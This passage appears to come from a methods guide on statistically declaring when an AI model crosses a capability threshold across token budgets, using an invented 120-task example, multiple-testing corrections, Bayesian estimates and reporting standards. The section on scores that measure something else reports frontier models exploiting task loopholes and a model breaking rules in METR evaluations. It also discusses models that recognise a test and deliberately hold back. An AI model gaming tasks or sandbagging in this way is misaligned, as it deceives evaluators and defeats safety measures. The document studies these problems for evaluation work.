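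Trying several prompts is still good practice. If some prompts really work better than others, the best one comes closest to what the model can do, and testing only one could miss a crossing. The evaluators should use one set of tasks to choose the prompt and another to measure the score. If they fixed the list of prompts in advance, they could instead use all the tasks for both and compute a simultaneous band that covers every prompt as well as every budget. Such a band isn't enough if they rewrote the prompts in response to results on the same tasks.

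The same bias affects rankings of models. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and measuring how far the winner's score in each resample exceeds its score on all the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the joint leaders' score of 79.2% was an estimated 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in that benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Among closely matched models, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

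Xu and colleagues tested the correction by choosing a winner on half of the tasks and rescoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73, but some error remains, so the correction is less reliable than a rerun on fresh tasks.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied automated prompt searches for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, on average. This gap is not all luck, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so the gap also includes any real advantage of the best prompt over the others.

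Another comparison in the same experiment better isolates the effect of luck. Zhang and colleagues picked the best prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both steps. Luck may have inflated the scores by slightly less than that, because half the questions are a less reliable guide to the best prompt than the full set.

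Outside readers may not know that a search took place. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tried a range of plausible prompts on embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as document search. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for those prompts. This needn't be deliberate, according to the paper, because a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

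### When the score measures something else

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the tasks and can solve 40% of the rest. It will score 52% and falsely cross a 50% threshold, and a larger sample of the same tasks would make the evaluators more confident in the wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training. Half of the 1,000 problems in Yang's test of token limits came from DeepScaleR's training data, which is one reason Yang repeated the comparison on new problems.

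A model may also get credit for a task by breaking the rules. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested sometimes exploited loopholes in task specifications, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke the rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. The estimated 50% time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those runs:

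| Rule-breaking runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

If the threshold were 50 hours, the first interval would support a claim that the model is below it, but the last estimate would be more than five times the threshold. Counting the runs as successes can produce a false crossing, while counting them as failures can hide a real one, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

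The scaffold and the scoring rule can also produce a score that depends little on the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the scaffold made the important decisions and the scorer checked only the form of the output. Seven models submitted identical results, and a set of invented records scored as high as the correct one. A scorer like this produces false crossings, and evaluators can check for this fault by submitting answers they know are wrong.

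If a model recognizes a test and deliberately holds back, its score will understate its capability, and evaluators may miss a crossing. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, but that doesn't establish that the model held back. A model that underperforms consistently will produce similar scores across runs and therefore a narrow band, so agreement between runs isn't evidence that the model was trying.

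## Choosing a procedure and writing the declaration

The following invented example compares the main procedures. Evaluators test a model on 120 tasks, drawn at random from a large pool, with a separate run at each of six token limits. The threshold is a score of 50%. A few tasks give partial credit, so a score need not correspond to a whole number of tasks. Each score has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Because the same tasks appear at every limit, the errors at any two limits have a correlation of 0.5.

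### Six scores and four procedures

Each procedure subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the score to get a lower bound. The multiplier is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound at a single limit. The Bonferroni correction for six tests sets each one at the 0.83% level, which raises the multiplier to 2.394.

The multiplier for a simultaneous lower band is 2.29, from a table in Dunnett's *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* (1955). Dunnett's method compares several treatments with one control. When the groups are of equal size, any two of the differences have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the control. The six scores here have the same correlation for another reason, so the same multiplier applies.

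| Token limit | Score | Pointwise bound | Simultaneous bound | Bonferroni bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42% | 34.6% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| 2 million | 49% | 41.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| 5 million | 58% | 50.6% | 47.7% | 47.2% |
| 10 million | 56% | 48.6% | 45.7% | 45.2% |
| 20 million | 57% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| 50 million | 60.5% | 53.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% |

Evaluators who scan the pointwise bounds from the smallest token limit upwards declare a crossing at 5 million tokens, where the bound is 50.6%. If the true score were just below 50% at all six limits, they would falsely declare a crossing about 19% of the time. The same bound would be good evidence at the 5% level if they had named 5 million tokens in advance as their only test.

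Testing from the largest limit down uses the same column. The bound at 50 million tokens is 53.1%, so the test there rejects. At 20 million it is 49.6%, so testing stops. The evaluators can declare that the model reaches 50% by 50 million tokens, with an error rate of at most 5%, but can declare nothing about the smaller limits.

The simultaneous band also clears the threshold only at 50 million tokens. It supports the same claim and allows thresholds to be chosen afterwards. For instance, it would show that the model reaches a 45% threshold at 5 million tokens.

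The band's lower limit is only 0.2 points above the 50% line. The evaluators estimated the standard error from 120 tasks, and Dunnett's table accounts for this with a multiplier of 2.32, which cuts the margin to less than 0.1 points. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the multiplier would be about 2.35 and the lower limit would fall below the line. A two-sided band, with a multiplier of about 2.62, would put the lower limit more than a point below it.

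The Bonferroni procedure allows for any possible correlation, but its bound at 50 million tokens is 49.7%, so the evaluators lose their only finding of a crossing.

A plot could make the crossing at 5 million tokens look much more secure than it is. Arawjo observes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI developers who plot error bars usually extend them one standard error either side of the score, often without a label. Such bars have only about 68% coverage, but readers tend to treat them as almost certain to contain the true value. Here, a strip of that width would have its lower edge at 53.5% at 5 million tokens and above 50% at every larger limit. For a model just below the threshold at every limit, the strip's lower edge would still be above the threshold at one or more limits about 45% of the time.

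If the evaluators had fixed the testing order in advance, their report could print this:

> The model reaches the 50% threshold at 50 million tokens (score 60.5%, one-sided 95% lower bound 53.1%, 120 tasks). Before seeing any results, we chose six token limits and decided to test them from largest to smallest. This procedure has at most a 5% chance of making any false declaration. Testing stopped at 20 million tokens, so we draw no conclusion about whether the model reaches the threshold at that limit or a smaller one.

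Without the last sentence, some readers would take the declaration to mean that the model needs 50 million tokens, even though the observed scores at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens are all above 50%.

### False alarms and late alarms

A 5% error rate limits false alarms, but when a declaration triggers safety measures, a late alarm may do more harm than a false one. Drug regulators have faced the same choice. Benda (2017), in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on European drug regulation, argues that adjusting for the number of tests is counterproductive when many tests are used to flag a potential risk. *JSM 2017 type 1 error control* (2017), also a set of slides, cites the international guideline on statistics for clinical trials, which accepts such adjustments in safety work but warns that missing a real harm is "usually of more concern".

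Late alarms are also likely for a reason unrelated to multiple testing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model a set of tests that can only reveal dangers up to the system's true level, so the estimated danger is never too high. Let $y$ be the true level, $y^*$ the threshold and $r(u)$ the sensitivity of the tests to danger at level $u$. The probability that testing has revealed the crossing is

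$$1-\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The probability of detection is zero at the moment of crossing and grows as the system moves past the threshold. With a constant sensitivity $r$, the system has to be about $0.7/r$ past the threshold before detection is more likely than not, and $3/r$ past it for a 95% chance. A stricter statistical standard would add to that delay, but we can't use this model to decide how strict the standard should be, because it has no false alarms.

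A simple calculation shows what a given standard implies about the two costs. Suppose the model's true score at one token limit is either just below 50% or exactly 60%, and that the two are equally likely before the study. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $D$ the cost of missing a real crossing. The expected cost is lowest if the evaluators declare a crossing whenever

$$\frac{f_{60}(x)}{f_{50}(x)} \ge \frac{F}{D},$$

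where $x$ is the observed score and $f_{60}(x)$ and $f_{50}(x)$ are its probability densities under the two true scores. With a standard error of 4.5 points, each kind of bound corresponds to a particular ratio of costs.

| Bound at one limit | Score needed | Chance of detecting a true 60% | Best if a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 20% error rate | 53.8% | 92% | About half as much as a missed crossing |
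| Pointwise, 5% error rate | 57.4% | 72% | 3.3 times as much |
| Simultaneous over six limits, 5% error rate | 60.3% | 47% | 14 times as much |

Few people would say that restricting a harmless model is 14 times as bad as failing to restrict a dangerous one. If the model's true score is usually well below the threshold, the prior odds justify some extra strictness. Even then, a developer that applies the simultaneous bound to a safety trigger should be able to defend that choice.

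More data would reduce both errors. To make the simultaneous bound as close to the score as the pointwise one, the evaluators would need $(2.29/1.645)^2 \approx 1.9$ times as many tasks, or 233 instead of 120. If each task costs hundreds of dollars to run, or experts have to write new ones, that may be impractical.

There is also a good case against tolerating false alarms, because they delay releases, take up investigators' time and, when repeated, teach people to ignore the next one. If a developer scanned six limits in this way for each of five successive models, all just below the threshold and each tested on fresh tasks, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64%. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and outside experts need good documentation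 to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution.

Leaving the error rate unstated also lets each side choose its reading. From the six scores above, a critic can use one "95%" bound to announce a crossing at 5 million tokens, and a developer that wants to avoid restrictions can use another, the Bonferroni bound, to announce none.

Evaluators who want earlier alarms do better to raise $\alpha$ than to use a procedure whose real error rate is unknown. Suppose they had decided before the study to test from the largest limit down at a 10% error rate. The multiplier would be 1.28, and the bounds would be 54.7% at 50 million tokens, 51.2% at 20 million, 50.2% at 10 million and 52.2% at 5 million. The bound at 2 million would be 43.2%, which is below the threshold, so testing would stop there. They could then declare the threshold reached at 5 million tokens, as the upward scan does, but with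 an error rate guaranteed not to exceed 10%. The upward scan's error rate can reach 19%. They would lose the guarantee if they switched to 10% after seeing the scores.

### An alert followed by a fresh run

The right error rate also depends on what the declaration triggers. The *JSM 2017* slides list possible responses to a safety signal in a clinical trial, from closer monitoring to halting the trial, and raise the question of how much evidence each one requires. An AI developer could likewise require a stronger signal for expensive measures than for mild ones.

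A two-stage rule does this. In the first stage, the evaluators check the pointwise lower bounds from the smallest token limit upwards and raise an alert at the first limit where the bound clears the threshold. In the second, they run the model at that limit on fresh tasks and declare a crossing only if the new lower bound also clears the threshold. In the invented study, the alert comes at 5 million tokens, so the second stage is a single test at that limit.

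That test needs no adjustment for the six limits. The first-stage results determine where it takes place, but they don't affect the fresh results. If each fresh test has an error rate of at most $\alpha$, then

$$P(\text{false confirmation}) = \sum_{b:\,\theta(b)<c} P(\text{alert at } b)\,P(\text{fresh test at } b \text{ rejects}) \le \alpha.$$

The inequality holds because the alert can occur at only one limit, so the alert probabilities add up to at most 1. The bound holds whatever level the first stage uses, so evaluators who worry about late alerts could run that stage at 20% and still keep the error rate of confirmed declarations at or below 5%. With the 5% scan used here, false confirmations would occur in at most about 0.9% of studies, since false alerts occur in at most 19% and the fresh test confirms at most 5% of those.

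The tasks have to be new, because a lucky result often comes from an easy set of tasks. If a model just below the threshold cleared the bound and the evaluators reran it on the same tasks, it would clear the bound again about 24% of the time, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two results. On new tasks, it would do so only 5% of the time.

The second stage also has to be large enough. The score of 58% at 5 million tokens stands out slightly from its neighbours, so the true score there may well be lower, say 56%. If it is 56%, a fresh run on 120 tasks would confirm the crossing only about 38% of the time, and an 80% chance would take about 420 tasks. All of these tasks are run at one token limit, so the second stage needs fewer runs than enlarging the whole study.

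A failed confirmation doesn't show that the alert was false. If the fresh score were 55%, the one-sided bounds would be about 47.6% and 62.4%, which would neither confirm nor rule out a crossing. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance whether the temporary measures lapse after a failed confirmation or stay in place until an upper bound falls below the threshold. It also has to limit the number of confirmatory runs, because repeating them until one succeeds would bring back the problem the second stage was meant to solve.

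McCaslin and colleagues' standard contains something close to the first stage. In one of its example passages, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence against a dangerous capability, while a score of 60% or more is minor evidence for it and calls for further testing. The passage doesn't specify what the further testing must show. Reaching one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also leads to further assessment, but the company doesn't commit to a new statistical test.

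### The probability of a crossing

An alternative to controlling an error rate is to estimate the probability that the model has reached the threshold. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that decisions near a threshold need probabilistic criteria. They give the example of a policy with a threshold of 25% correct answers, under which it would be odd to treat a score of 24.9% as harmless and one of 25.1% as dangerous.

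Their method is a hierarchical Bayesian model. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior distribution, which expresses what the evaluators believed beforehand, to produce a posterior distribution for the true score. The share of the posterior at or above the threshold is the probability that the evaluated model has reached it. In a hierarchical model, groups of results, such as those from coding and reasoning tasks, have separate success rates drawn from a common distribution. Through partial pooling, the method pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly where a group has little data.

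Partial pooling suits groups with no natural order, but token limits are ordered, so evaluators also have to assume something about the shape of the curve. The next table applies three such assumptions to the six scores, each with a flat prior, which gives all values equal weight. The first treats every limit separately. The second has the curve level off at 5 million tokens, which amounts to complete pooling from there on. The third has the score rise by the same amount with every tenfold increase in tokens.

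| Token limit | Separate scores | Level from 5 million | Steady rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| 2 million | 41% | 41% | 34% |
| 5 million | 96% | 99% | 76% |
| 10 million | 91% | 99% | 94% |
| 20 million | 94% | 99% | 99% |
| 50 million | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

Under all three curve shapes, the model has almost certainly reached 50% at 50 million tokens. At 5 million, the probability that it has ranges from 76% to 99% depending on the shape, and it is hard to tell from the scores which shape is right.

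The choice of prior also affects the result. Suppose results from earlier models had led the evaluators to expect a score of about 45% at 5 million tokens, give or take 5 points. The probability that the model reaches 50% at that limit, considered on its own, would then be 74% instead of 96%. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is a common objection to Bayesian methods, but reply that stating the prior lets others criticize it, and that evaluators can simulate data from it to check that it makes sense. This reply is more convincing when the evaluators write the prior down before the study, because a developer that picks it afterwards can change the probability by about 20 points.

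Luettgau and colleagues also say that their approach needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons, because one model estimates everything at once. If the prior and the assumed curve are right, a stated probability of 90% is indeed correct whichever limit the evaluators look at, but the approach doesn't control the false-positive rate. With flat priors and separate scores, declaring a crossing at the first limit where the probability exceeds 95% is the same as scanning pointwise bounds upward, so the error rate is again up to 19%.

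Flat priors on separate scores aren't neutral about crossings either. If each of six scores is independently as likely to be above 50% as below it, there is a 98% chance before the study begins that at least one is above. If the model had scored exactly 50% at every limit, the posterior probability of a crossing somewhere would be 86%.

Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. This rule needs particular care because a model tested on very few tasks has a wide interval that could contain almost any other, which can lead evaluators to mistake a shortage of data for evidence of no difference.

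A probability makes the trade-off between errors easy to state. If a missed crossing does harm $D$ and a false alarm does harm $F$, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a crossing exceeds $F/(F+D)$. A developer that considers a missed crossing four times as bad as a false alarm would act at 20%, which the probability reaches at 2 million tokens under all three assumptions.

Bayesian methods can also answer threshold questions that an average score can't. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates the number of prompts on which the probability of a behavior exceeds a chosen level. In a comparison of two models on 80 prompts, the first model won on 41, but the posterior put its chance of winning above 75% on only 23. The method updates its estimates after every answer, so evaluators can use the next run on the prompt with the least certain outcome.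 A policy on reliable capability could base its threshold on such a count.

Evaluators can use simulation to check how often a Bayesian interval contains the true value, as they would for any other interval. Such checks sometimes find problems. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that one Bayesian method for comparing pass–fail results performed worse beyond about 125 items.

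### What to use and what to report

The table below matches each claim to a procedure. The last column gives the result for the invented study at the 5% level, assuming the evaluators had planned that procedure in advance.

| Claim | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches $c$ at a named budget | One-sided lower bound at that budget | Supported at 50 million tokens |
| The model reaches $c$ at some budget | Simultaneous lower band, or a single test at the largest budget if the curve can't fall | Supported, by 0.2 points |
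| The model first reaches $c$ no later than some budget | Tests in a fixed order from the largest budget down, or an upward scan of a cumulative curve | No later than 50 million |
| The model stays below $c$ at every tested budget | Pointwise upper bounds, all of which must be below $c$ | Not supported |
| The first crossing lies in an interval named in advance | Upper bounds up to its start and a lower bound at its end, each at the full error rate | Supported for "after 1 million and no later than 50 million" |
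| The first crossing lies in an interval found from the data | Two fixed-order sequences at half the error rate each, or a two-sided simultaneous band if the threshold may change | Fixed order: no later than 50 million, with no lower limit |
| The model's curve differs from another model's | Global envelope test with shuffled runs, or a simultaneous band for the difference | Needs a second model |
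| The model has probably reached $c$ | Bayesian model with a stated prior and curve | 76% to 99% at 5 million tokens |

A reader can check a declaration only if the report gives enough detail, and few reports do. McCaslin and colleagues developed a reporting standard with 28 criteria, refined with feedback from 23 experts. They ask developers to state, among other things, which scores would rule a capability in or out, whether they set those scores before the test, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. They also ask for the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval with its confidence level. The uncertainty criterion doesn't cover whether an interval applies to one budget or the whole curve, which is the difference between the results at 5 million and 50 million tokens above.

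The European drug regulation guidance in *multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024) uses "control of type I error" as shorthand for strong control of the family-wise error rate. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and some labs leave even the type of interval unclear. Arawjo gives the example of a note in which Anthropic says its error bars come from "bootstrap sampling within problems" without specifying whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals.

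A report that declares a threshold reached, or not reached, should state:

- the exact claim, the threshold and the date on which the evaluators fixed them, along with any later changes;
- every budget, prompt and domain they tested, including those they left out of the figure, and the order of testing if it matters;
- whether they ran the model afresh at each budget or built a cumulative curve from one set of runs, and how they scored runs that hit the limit;
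- the number of tasks, runs per task and families of related tasks, and whether the claim covers only those tasks or others like them;
- the type of interval, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, its confidence level, and whether that level applies to each budget or to the whole curve;
- for a Bayesian probability, the prior, the assumed curve and the result under at least one reasonable alternative;
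- the result that would have led to the opposite conclusion, and what the developer does if the evidence supports neither.
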